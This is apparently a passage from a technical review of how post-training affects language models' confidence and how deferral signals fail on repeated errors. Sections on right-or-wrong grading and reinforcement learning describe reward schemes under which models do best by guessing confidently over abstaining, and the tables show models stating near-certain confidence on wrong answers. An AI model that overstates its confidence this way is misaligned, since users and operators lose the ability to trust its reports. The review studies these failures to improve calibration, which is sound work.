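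*The Alignment Paradox* concludes from this that DPO drives the model's probabilities towards certainty. That conclusion applies to endless training, and the pressure towards certainty fades quickly. The margin can also grow because the rejected answer becomes less likely, without the preferred one becoming more likely. In the paper's experiments with Mistral-7B-Instruct, one pass through 3,000 preference pairs raised the number of errors at a probability of 0.95 or more by less than 2%, while eight passes raised it by 49%.

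**Right-or-wrong grading** gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum, Vempala et al., 2025) points out that most tests developers use to compare models are graded this way. A guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05, while "I don't know" scores 0. A model that always guesses therefore scores higher than an otherwise identical one that sometimes abstains.

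This explains why models guess. Using the same grading as the reward in reinforcement learning can also make them assign high probabilities to their guesses. In the example with three answers, a model that gives each answer as often as it is likely to be right has an expected reward of 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345. A model that always gives the first answer has an expected reward of 0.40, so the reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on an answer that is wrong 60% of the time. Taken to its limit, this kind of training would give every answer a score of 1, and a deferral system could not rank the answers. Developers stop training before it gets that far, and often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

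*The Alignment Paradox* followed these stages in Tülu 3, a publicly documented series of models built on LLaMA-3.1-8B. The last stage of Tülu 3's training is reinforcement learning with automatic right-or-wrong checks. The table gives coverage and selective risk at a threshold of 0.95, computed from the paper's percentages. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible first tokens of the answer, and is zero when one token has all the probability.

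| Stage | Coverage | Selective risk | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.8% | 4.1% | 3.63 |
| After SFT | 14.4% | 8.0% | 2.82 |
| After DPO | 24.1% | 11.6% | 2.15 |
| After reinforcement learning | 28.5% | 13.5% | 1.94 |

Each stage increased both coverage and risk. Each also used new data, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the objective from that of the examples. A second series, built on Mistral-7B, is harder to interpret. Confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. The SFT model wrote full sentences instead of bare names, and ordinary words with several possible alternatives pulled its average token probability below 0.95. At a threshold of 0.80, the SFT model made slightly more confident errors than the base model.

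### Five base models and their instruct versions

The paper's main experiment compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their instruct versions. Each model answered 22,267 factual questions, 12,509 from PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, and 9,758 from TriviaQA. The models always chose the most probable next token. The confidence score was the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. A program marked an answer as right if it matched a known name for the correct entity. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and agreed that 493 were genuine.

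The number of wrong answers scoring at least 0.95 grew by a factor of 10 to 35. For Mistral-7B, the base model had 2,378 right and 97 wrong answers at that level, so a threshold of 0.95 would keep 2,475 answers with a selective risk of 3.9%. The instruct model had 4,133 right and 1,366 wrong, so the same threshold would keep 5,499 answers with a selective risk of 24.8%. The results for all five pairs follow.

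| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, instruct | Coverage, base | Coverage, instruct | Selective risk, base | Selective risk, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 11.1% | 24.7% | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 8.7% | 31.1% | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 6.5% | 25.1% | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 7.8% | 23.9% | 3.2% | 10.5% |
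| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 13.0% | 39.6% | 3.7% | 23.5% |

Selective risk rose by a factor of 3 to 10, less than the number of errors did, because the instruct models also had more right answers above the threshold. The increase can still make using the model worse than sending every question to a person, which has a loss of 1.00 per question if a deferral has a loss of 1 and an error a loss of 20. With a threshold of 0.95, the Mistral base model has an average loss of 0.98 per question, and the instruct model has an average loss of 1.98.

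### Coverage, accuracy and prompts

These comparisons hold the threshold fixed, so part of the increase could come from a uniform rise in confidence. Comparing the two models at the same coverage would show whether the ranking got worse. The paper doesn't do this, but its counts allow a rough check.

To keep as many answers as the instruct model, the Mistral base model would have to accept its next 3,024 most confident answers. Its selective risk would match the instruct model's only if 42% of those were wrong. That is unlikely for answers scored just below 0.95 by a model with an ECE of 0.097. The required error rates for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, 35% and 33%, also seem implausibly high. But for LLaMA and Mistral-Nemo they are only 13% and 14%, which a well-calibrated model could easily have on answers scored between about 0.8 and 0.95. For those two pairs, a higher threshold might undo most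 of the harm.

The instruct models were also 8 to 11 percentage points less accurate, which would increase the number of confident wrong answers even if the scores behaved as before. This explains little of the increase, because the share of wrong answers scoring 0.95 or more also rose, from 0.9% for the Mistral base model to 10.5% for the instruct model.

The difference in prompts may matter more. The base models saw an instruction and two solved examples before each question, while the instruct models received the instruction in their usual chat format. To separate the effects of prompting and training, the paper also tested three instruct models with a prompt containing only the question and a space for the answer.

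| Model | Base, with examples | Instruct, chat format | Instruct, bare prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

With the bare prompt, the instruct models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models. The paper attributes most of the increase to changes in the model's weights, but its counts don't support this for every model. About half of Mistral's increase remained with the bare prompt, a third of Qwen's and only 15% of LLaMA's. The prompts also differed, although the paper describes them as identical. The templates in its appendix show that the bare prompt lacks the instruction and examples in the base model's prompt. Without them, an instruct model may write longer answers, which could lower its average token probability. A cleaner test would give both versions the same examples.

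Several figures also conflict. In the main results, Mistral's accuracy falls from 52.3% to 41.6% after post-training, but in a breakdown by question set it rises from 28.5% to 38.2% on PopQA and from 45.1% to 59.6% on TriviaQA. The breakdown lists 63 confident errors for the base model and 1,630 for the instruct model, while the main results list 97 and 1,366. The 1,630 figure also appears elsewhere as the count for the instruct model after an extra round of DPO. Selective risk computed from the breakdown is 1.1% for the base model and 15.4% for the instruct model. Confident errors increase after post-training in both versions, but the size of the effect is uncertain. It is also unclear how far the result extends to the largest current models, since none of the models tested has more than 15 billion parameters.

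### Where in the network the confidence appears

The paper used the logit lens to see how a confident error develops. This method applies a model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer, showing which token would lead if processing stopped there. In Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, the margin between the two leading tokens stayed near zero until about layer 26, then grew to more than 4 within a few layers.

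The late increase in the margin is limited evidence about the cause of confident errors, because the study selected answers whose final probability was at least 0.95, which guarantees a large final margin. Confident right answers had the same late increase, and so did the base model's few confident errors. There was a clearer difference in the rank of the correct answer. When Mistral was confidently wrong, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 6 for TriviaQA questions and 42 for PopQA questions. The model was therefore seldom choosing between two close candidates on obscure subjects, and the size of the final margin was little help in detecting errors.

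The paper also states that there is no early sign of these errors inside the network, yet its probes, trained on the activations, separated confident right answers from confident wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.81. The logit lens can only reveal information that already favours particular output tokens, whereas a probe can use other patterns.

The most direct evidence that post-training damages ranking comes from semantic entropy, which measures agreement between samples by how widely their answers spread over different meanings. The paper's text reports that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 on base models to 0.51 on instruct models, because most confident errors recur when the model is asked again. Uniform inflation of confidence could not cause a fall that large. But neither number appears in the paper's tables, where the closest results are AUROCs of 0.535 and 0.516 for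 agreement between samples, measured only on instruct-model answers with a probability of at least 0.95. If the 0.51 also covers only those high-probability answers and the 0.78 covers all questions, part of the fall comes from comparing different sets of questions.

### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

A model may be confidently wrong because it learned a false fact or never learned the true one. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) looks for a different case, in which the model can produce the right answer but confidently gives a wrong one. The follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), tests more prompts and checks more carefully whether the model has the knowledge.

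*HACK* counted a model as knowing the answer to a question if all six of its attempts matched the reference, one using the most probable tokens and five with some randomness. Three solved examples preceded each question. By this test, the base versions of Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B knew the answers to about two thirds of TriviaQA questions and one third of those in Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. The researchers then asked the known questions again with a different introduction and only one solved example. The introductions were mostly harmless, such as a request for accurate answers, but the models now got 4% to 6% of the known TriviaQA questions wrong and 7% to 14% of those from Natural Questions. Llama, for instance, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when told to be truthful and accurate.

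Six matching answers could still be a poor test of knowledge, so the study checked the test with steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to push it towards truthful answers. Steering can't supply facts that a model lacks. It corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of errors on questions the model had failed in all six attempts. This supports the distinction between known and unknown questions, though steering left most errors on known questions uncorrected.

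Both studies count an error as confident if the model's confidence is above the threshold that best separates its right answers from its wrong ones. In *HACK*, between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions were confident, depending on the model, the question set and the confidence score. Given the error rates above, that is roughly 0.3% to 6% of all known questions. The standard can be lenient, because in one of the first study's settings the best threshold on Mistral's token probability was only 0.5.

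Comparing a fixed threshold with a separate threshold for each model helps to separate inflated confidence from damage to the ranking. In the setting above, about 20% of the base model's errors had a probability above 0.5, while about 20% of the instruct model's were above 0.9. A fixed threshold would therefore let through many more of the instruct model's errors. With a separate threshold for each model, the result depends on the confidence measure. On Natural Questions, the share of Mistral's errors that were confident by token probability fell from 39.6% for the base model to 28.7% for the instruct model, but by semantic entropy it rose from 20.0% to 31.2%. Post-training seems to have mostly shifted the scale of the token probabilities here, while making agreement between samples, which semantic entropy measures, less useful.

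The confident errors were also systematic. For the Mistral base model on Natural Questions, the sets of confident errors under two different introductions overlapped by 41% on average, compared with 14% for same-sized sets of randomly chosen errors. Rewording the question could expose some of these errors, since the model can answer another form of it correctly.

### Changing the objective

Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing wrong answers on tests that grade answers as right or wrong. With a stated confidence target t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering then has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. For t = 0.95 the penalty is 19 points. This is equivalent to Chow's rule with a loss of 0 for a right answer, 1 for a deferral and 20 for an error, because subtracting each loss from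 1 gives the same scores. The proposal changes how developers compare models, so it would reduce overconfidence only if they trained for the new scores.

Damani, Puri, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the training reward. Their model gives an answer and a stated confidence q, and the reward is 1 − (q − 1)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. Suppose the answer has a 0.40 chance of being right. Stating a confidence of 1 gives an expected reward of −0.20, while stating 0.40 gives 0.16, the highest possible. In general, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, the chance of being right. That maximum is p², so the model still does best by choosing its most probable answer. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, ECE was 0.03, compared with 0.37 when the reward depended only on whether the answer was right, with almost no loss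 of accuracy. The method needs training questions with checkable answers, and it corrects the model's stated confidence, not necessarily its token probabilities.

*The Alignment Paradox* proposes a bounded version of DPO that does not widen the margin indefinitely. It replaces βΔ in the loss with the smaller of βΔ and a ceiling, so a pair stops affecting training once its margin reaches the ceiling. The ceiling is 3.8 when the starting model is certain and lower when it is unsure. After eight passes through the preference data, Mistral-7B-Instruct made 1,559 confident errors with the bounded version, 35% fewer than the 2,409 it made with standard DPO. It was also more accurate, at 47.6% against 43.8%, and kept its score on MMLU.

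After one pass, however, the reduction was only 2.4%. The model made 1,615 confident errors before this training and 1,480 after ten passes of the bounded version, so the method mainly prevents further damage from long training. Making the ceiling depend on the starting model's uncertainty added little. In a pilot with 2,000 questions, the model made 142 confident errors with a fixed ceiling, 138 with a variable one, and 153 with standard DPO.

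A change in ranking among answers with a probability of 0.95 or more is more relevant to deferral. The AUROC of token confidence among these answers was 0.61 before training, 0.56 after standard DPO and 0.71 after the bounded version. The three values are not strictly comparable because each model has different answers in this range. If the gain from the bounded version is real, a threshold above 0.95 would be more useful with that model.

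Xie and colleagues instead add another round of SFT after reinforcement learning. For open-ended answers, they compute a confidence score by asking the model whether its answer is correct and dividing the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". For multiple-choice tasks, they use the probability of the chosen option in the same way. They trained Qwen3-4B on seven tasks and on examples of judging its own answers, then repeated the experiment on the same data with DPO and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method.

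| Model | Average accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-4B | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| With further SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| With further GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| With further DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

SFT improved both ranking and calibration. According to the paper's summary, GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but ECE fell with both, and only DPO lowered the average AUROC. The original model had already been through reinforcement learning, so these results show only the effect of further training of that kind. The SFT result doesn't contradict the harm from SFT in the Tülu series, because Xie and colleagues trained the model directly on whether its answers were right and tested it on the same kinds of task.

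Accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 54.2% to 52.5%. On mathematics problems, training on the data set's solutions lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on correct solutions that the model had written raised it to 94.6%.

Xie and colleagues also tested the scores for a form of deferral, in which the system retrieved documents and answered a TriviaQA question again if its score was low. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions sent to retrieval only from 25% to 31%, because most scores were close to 0 or 1. After SFT, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%, which gave much finer control over the workload. SFT did less to improve the selection of questions for retrieval. Sending 19% of them raised accuracy by 8.3 percentage points after SFT, compared with 7.9 points when the original model sent 22%.

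## Token probabilities, repeated sampling and internal probes on repeated errors

Token probabilities, self-checks, probes and agreement between samples each work as a deferral signal only if wrong answers differ from right ones in a particular way. Errors that the model repeats every time may not show that difference.

### What each signal assumes about errors

Sequence probability, here the average log-probability of an answer's tokens, works as a deferral signal when a model that doesn't know the answer spreads its probability over several candidates, because each candidate then has a low probability. Repeated errors don't meet this condition, because an answer can recur on nearly every sample only if the model gives it most of the probability.

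Kadavath and colleagues' P(True) is the probability a model gives to "true" when it judges its own answer, a self-check like the one Xie and colleagues used. The check assumes that a model can recognise some errors that it can't avoid making. But if the shop's model answers "refund" because it has learned the wrong policy for electronics, it will probably approve the answer for the same reason.

To compute semantic entropy, the system asks the same question N times, groups the answers by meaning and takes

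SE = −Σ p_k ln p_k

where p_k is the share of the N answers in group k. If six of ten samples mean "refund", three "replace" and one "escalate", then SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90. Ten different meanings would give 2.30, the highest possible value, and ten identical ones give 0. The assumption is that wrong answers vary. If the model says "refund" ten times, the entropy is zero whether or not a refund is right.

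A probe reads a hidden state, the vector of activations at one layer of the network, often taken at the last token of the answer. It is trained on answers labelled right or wrong and doesn't need the model's output to vary. The method depends on right and wrong answers producing different activation patterns, and on the patterns in the training examples also appearing in new cases. A false fact that the model has stored in the same way as true ones may not produce a different pattern.

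### Errors that survive fifteen more samples

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how well these signals detect repeated errors. They took each model's most probable answer to a question and, when it was wrong, drew 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5. They counted the error as self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning and as inconsistent otherwise.

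This rule selects errors to which the model gives a very high probability. An answer with a probability of 0.95 on each sample has a 46% chance of appearing 15 times in a row, while one with a probability of 0.80 has a 4% chance. But the low temperature weakens the rule. With two possible one-token answers, a temperature of 0.5 turns probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 into 0.94 and 0.06, which raises the likelier answer's chance of appearing 15 times in a row from 4% to 40%. Some of the self-consistent errors would therefore vary between samples at a temperature of 1.

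For each model and question set, the researchers built two data sets, one whose errors were all self-consistent and another whose errors were all inconsistent. Both had the same number of errors and the same number of right answers. The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, followed by the range for self-consistent errors across four models on SciQ and TriviaQA.

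| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors | Self-consistent errors, all models and sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.75–0.86 |

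The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition. If every self-consistent error has zero entropy, each one ties with the right answers that also have zero entropy and ranks as more confident than all other right answers. AUROC is then half the share of right answers with zero entropy, so a value of 0.46 implies that 92% of right answers have zero entropy. The few values above 0.5 presumably arise because the ten samples used to compute entropy were different from those used to define the errors.

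Sequence probability remains somewhat informative on Llama because two answers that each recur 15 times can still have different probabilities. On SciQ, however, Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors ranked slightly above its right answers by this measure.

### Larger and newer models

Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

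This can make the deferral signal worse as the model improves. If both kinds of error are compared with the same correct answers, the AUROC for all errors is the average of the AUROCs for the two kinds, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose a small model makes 200 inconsistent and 50 self-consistent errors, and a larger one makes 50 of each. With Llama's figures for semantic entropy, AUROC falls from 0.80 for the small model to 0.67 for the larger one, even though the larger one makes fewer than half as many errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) points out that training models to decline questions has a similar effect, because as a model expresses uncertainty more often, a larger share of its remaining errors are confident ones.

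Tan and colleagues studied models from 2024. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, in *From Tokens to Semantics*. They used seven question sets and drew ten samples per question at a temperature of 1. For 39% to 99% of the questions that the model got wrong, depending on the question set, all ten samples were grouped as having the same meaning, so standard semantic entropy was zero.

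The 99% probably overstates how often the models repeated themselves. The study grouped summaries of financial texts by the similarity of their embeddings (numerical representations of meaning), which may hardly differ between two summaries with different figures. On GPT-5.4's summaries, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.49, but a version that uses the degree of similarity instead of fixed groups reached 0.75, which would have been impossible if the samples had been identical. A system should therefore compare long answers more finely before treating zero entropy as a sign of repeated errors.

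Token probabilities still helped on many questions with a single group. On six of the seven question sets, a score that combines token-level entropy with variation in confidence between samples had a higher median for wrong answers than for right ones. But 21% to 56% of wrong answers were scored as more certain than the median right answer, and a score with no information would give 50%.

*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts errors by whether they recur across samples and whether their tokens have high probability. Sampling can expose an error with high-probability tokens if the answer keeps changing, and token probabilities can expose a recurring error if its tokens have low probability. Neither can expose errors that recur and have high-probability tokens, which *DECK* calls entrenched.

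On TriviaQA, the best sampling score in that study had an AUROC of 0.81 for Llama-3-8B and 0.65 for GPT-4o, while the best token score had AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.68 for the same two models. Results were worse on 500 questions that have no answer, where the right response is to decline. Across three models, the best of six sampling scores reached 0.50 to 0.59, and the best of five token scores reached 0.48 to 0.51. These figures are slightly optimistic because the study chose the best score in each family using the same questions it used for evaluation.

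### What a probe can find

Probes did best in Tan and colleagues' comparison, but the conditions favoured them. Every wrong answer in the probes' training data was a self-consistent error, whereas an operator's labelled data would normally contain a mixture of errors, few of them self-consistent. The other detectors had no training labels, so part of the probes' lead may come from the labels rather than the hidden states.

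Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, made a fairer comparison by training a classifier on everything available outside the network, including the prompt, the answer's text, token scores and agreement between samples, and then adding hidden states. They tested two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on cybersecurity questions. On an open-ended task, naming the code for an attack technique or software weakness, hidden states raised AUROC by only 0.002 to 0.004. There was little room for improvement, because for one model the code it gave was enough to predict errors with an AUROC of 0.98. On multiple-choice questions, hidden states added 0.03 for one model and 0.06 for the other, and the larger gain fell to 0.04 once the classifier also had the model's full response.

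Li and colleagues did not report results separately for repeated errors. Agreement between samples does not help detect these errors, so hidden states could add more on them than on other errors. But nobody has yet compared a probe with an equally well-trained classifier on repeated errors.

A probe can work only if the model has stored the relevant information. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a synthetic task with about 50 possible values, in which a probe on the last layer recovered the right value in 74% of the cases where the model had given a wrong one. In those cases the model had the information but hadn't used it. Chauhan's unanswerable questions had no right answer to recover, and a last-layer probe on Llama-3-8B did no better than chance. A probe on an intermediate layer still found a weak signal, so the choice of layer matters.

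In an example from *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a small Qwen model used 30 instead of 7 for the days in a week and stated a confidence of 5 out of 5, but a probe gave it a high error score. However, probes transfer poorly between tasks. In the same paper, probes trained on mathematics had an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.55 on commonsense science questions, compared with 0.63 to 0.69 for probes trained on those questions. Tan and colleagues found a smaller drop in performance between trivia and science questions, which are more alike.

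### Using another model's hidden states

Self-consistent errors often differ between models, so Tan and colleagues added a second model, the verifier. It reads the question and the first model's answer, and a separate probe predicts from the verifier's hidden states whether the answer is right. The combined score is

score = (1 − λ) × (score from the first model's probe) + λ × (score from the verifier's probe)

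with λ chosen on validation data. For self-consistent errors by Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.87. Over all models and question sets, the gain was 0.01 to 0.08 for probes trained on the same question set, and 0.05 to 0.10 for probes trained on the other.

Most of the gain can come from using a larger model as the verifier. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a 70-billion-parameter verifier had an AUROC of 0.87 without the first model's probe and 0.88 with it. With a 72-billion-parameter verifier, the best λ was 1, which gives the first model's hidden states no weight. Verifiers with 3 billion parameters raised AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.02. A system that can run a 70-billion-parameter verifier could also use that model to answer the question, so the cost comparison should include this option.

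The verifier needs only the text of the answer, so this part of the method also works when the first model is closed. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) also removes the need for labels by measuring how improbable the answer's tokens are under the verifier. Both methods fail on errors that the two models share. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) adds disagreement between models to disagreement between samples, and warns that the combined score can be too confident when the models have similar training data.

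### Reasoning makes wrong answers coincide

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested how this affects repeated errors in two Qwen3 models that can run with reasoning on or off. Both modes use the same weights, so differences in training can't explain the results. With reasoning off, the models still wrote about 1,400 tokens per problem, compared with 6,300 with it on.

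The study drew eight samples per problem and measured how often wrong answers coincide. If n of the samples are wrong and n_a of them give the particular wrong answer a, the collision index is

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

C is the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random from the samples are the same. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 10, and two of the eight samples get it right. If the other six answers are all different, C is 0 and 10 wins a vote with two votes to one for each wrong answer. If four are 12, one is 15 and one is 18, then C = (4 × 3)/(6 × 5) = 0.40 and 12 wins with four votes. The model's accuracy on the samples is 25% in both cases.

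The table gives the average collision index with reasoning off and on, and the share of problems on which at most three of the eight samples were right. When four or more samples are right, a majority vote almost always gives the right answer.

| Benchmark | Collision index, 8B | Collision index, 32B | Problems mostly wrong, 8B | Problems mostly wrong, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 | 11.4% → 3.4% | 11.8% → 3.0% |
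| AIME | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 | 79.8% → 17.0% | 78.7% → 13.9% |
| AMC | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 | 30.5% → 6.0% | 31.4% → 4.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 | 47.0% → 33.9% | 38.8% → 27.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 | 21.4% → 15.0% | 18.6% → 11.4% |

The collision index rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons. Reasoning also solves many problems, so the remaining errors come from a harder set, and the index might have risen because harder problems lead to the same wrong answer more often. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where both modes made at least two errors. The index rose in all nine comparisons with enough problems, though only three of the confidence intervals exclude zero. The evidence is therefore the consistent direction of the change, and it comes from two models in one family.

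The paper also cites a fall in the number of distinct answers, from 522 to 339 for the 8B model on MATH-500. This is weaker evidence, because the model gave about 620 wrong answers with reasoning off and only about 170 with it on. Fewer wrong answers would produce fewer distinct ones even if they matched each other no more often.

The two effects in the table influence voting in opposite ways. Reasoning models' wrong answers coincide more, but the share of problems on which most of their samples are wrong is 2.7 times smaller on average. Althoubi first reported that voting helped non-reasoning models three times as much as reasoning models on MATH-500 (3.5 percentage points against 1.1), but withdrew the claim because the reasoning models had less room to improve. Each group gained a quarter of the improvement available to it. Althoubi also withdrew a measure based on problems that a model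 gets wrong on every sample, because it too depended on accuracy. Among problems where one to three samples were right, voting produced the right answer on 9.8% for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

Giving more confident samples more weight in the vote did not help. The study tried seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote. The weighted vote differed from the majority vote in 1.5% of cases and was right in 56.3% of those, so even a real advantage would add less than one percentage point to accuracy.

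We can infer little about deferral from this result, because weighted voting uses confidence to choose between answers to the same question, whereas deferral uses it to rank answers to different questions. Agreement between samples was still useful for deferral. With reasoning on, its AUROC on MMLU-Pro fell from 0.85 to 0.72 for the 8B model and from 0.87 to 0.77 for the 32B model, but it hardly changed on GPQA-Diamond.

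Multiple-choice questions also limit how high these values can go, because some right answers are lucky guesses. Gemma-3-12B got 39% of the four-option GPQA-Diamond questions right. If it knew some answers and guessed the rest at random, it knew 18%, and about half of its right answers were luck. No signal from the model can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so AUROC could not exceed 0.74. The observed 0.61 is poor, but less poor against a maximum of 0.74 than against 1.

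### When a signal reverses direction

For some models or tasks, a higher score can mean a less reliable answer. Althoubi fitted a formula that predicts whether an answer is right from six signals, including the log-probability of the answer's tokens. For the 8B model, the weight on log-probability was +0.13 with reasoning off and −0.18 with it on. This may be because the reasoning has already determined the answer, so the final tokens are almost certain whether or not the reasoning was sound.

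The paper's summary describes this as log-probability predicting errors when reasoning is on, which overstates the result. The weight applies only among answers with similar values on the other five signals, including agreement, so log-probability could still rank answers correctly by itself. The weights also have no confidence intervals, and the 32B model's weight stayed negative in both modes.

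Althoubi used low entropy over the answer's tokens as a sign of reliability. For Olmo-3-Think-32B, this signal had an AUROC of 0.80 on the AIME competition problems but 0.39, worse than chance, on MATH-500. Although both sets are mathematics, a system that kept only the low-entropy answers would tend to raise the accuracy of the answers it kept on AIME and lower it on MATH-500.

Signals from inside the network can reverse too. In *Self-Attention as Transport*, Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026) studied how freely a model's attention moves information between parts of a text. Wrong answers were associated with unusually restricted flow on HaluEval, a general test set, and with unusually diffuse flow on MedHallu, a medical one. An operator with labelled cases from the same model and task can correct a reversal by flipping the score, which turns an AUROC of 0.39 into 0.61. Without those cases,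 the operator can't tell whether to defer answers with high scores or low ones.

### Early commitment to a wrong path

A reasoning model may settle on a wrong approach long before it answers. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, looked for signs of this in token probabilities. They trained classifiers to predict failure from the uncertainty in the first 128 to 2,048 tokens of the reasoning, and compared them with a classifier that used the full reasoning. If the model settles on its approach early, the later tokens should add mostly noise, so a classifier that uses only the beginning should predict failure better.

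An early window did better than the full text in 14 of 23 combinations of model and task. The paper classifies these as committed failure. In the other nine, uncertainty kept building and the full text was generally the better guide. The paper reports that its predictions held in 20 of the 23 cases. But it counts a case as committed only if an early window did better, so the 14 committed cases agree with the prediction by definition and don't test it. Choosing the best of several windows also favours a positive result. The average advantage was only 0.013 in PR-AUC, a measure of how well a classifier finds failures without raising false alarms.

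On GPQA-Diamond, one study compared token uncertainty from a single answer with agreement among 15 answers. PR-AUC was about 0.42 for token uncertainty and 0.78 for agreement. Using both added 0.03 to 0.05 over agreement alone, but the confidence intervals include zero. The study didn't separate repeated failures from the rest, but agreement's advantage presumably comes from failures where the samples differ.

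Tan and colleagues' AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ allow a rough estimate of how many repeated errors each signal would catch. If the system sets its threshold to defer 20% of the right answers, a score with no information would catch 20% of the self-consistent errors. Assuming that scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, sequence probability and P(True) would each catch about 35%, the probe trained on science questions 62%, and the cross-model probe 77%. Semantic entropy would catch about 13%, because the system would first defer the few right answers on which the samples disagree and then choose at random among the remaining answers.

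## What current models' stated confidence is worth

Companies that sell access to a model often withhold its token probabilities and rarely expose its activations, and sampling many answers to the same question is expensive. Asking a model to state its confidence takes only an extra sentence in the prompt, so it works with any model. Its value depends on how much the stated confidence helps a system decide which answers to keep.

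### Eliciting a number, and answers bunched at the top

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, used a typical prompt. It asks for an answer to a multiple-choice question and a whole number from 0 to 100, and explains that 100 means certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among four options. Other researchers ask for a probability for every option, for a rating in a separate step after the answer, or for a forecast before the model has tried the task.

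Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six models as agents that used software tools to search a folder of documents about invented financial cases before answering. Each model answered 41 questions three times under two conditions. The folder held only the relevant documents in the "clean" condition, and many others as well in the "buried" condition.

With a clean folder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of at least 90 for all 123 answers. The mean was 98.5, but only 83% of the answers were right. A threshold of 90 would accept every answer, including the 17% that were wrong. The operator could raise the threshold to 98 or 99. Scores this close together can still rank the answers well, but they leave few thresholds to choose from, because a whole-number scale has only eleven values from 90 to 100.

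In the buried condition, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 spread its confidence more widely than GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Stated confidence | GPT-5.6 Sol: answers | GPT-5.6 Sol: right | Fable 5: answers | Fable 5: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 118 | 81% | 81 | 89% |
| 80–89 | 3 | 33% | 26 | 65% |
| 60–79 | 2 | 0% | 5 | 100% |
| 0–59 | 0 | – | 6 | 17% |

A threshold of 90 would defer five of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers and raise accuracy from 78.9% to 81.4%. For Fable 5, it would defer 37 and raise accuracy from 80.5% to 88.9%. Sánchez doesn't report AUROC, but if answers in the same row count as ties, its value calculated from the table is about 0.57 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.70 for Fable 5.

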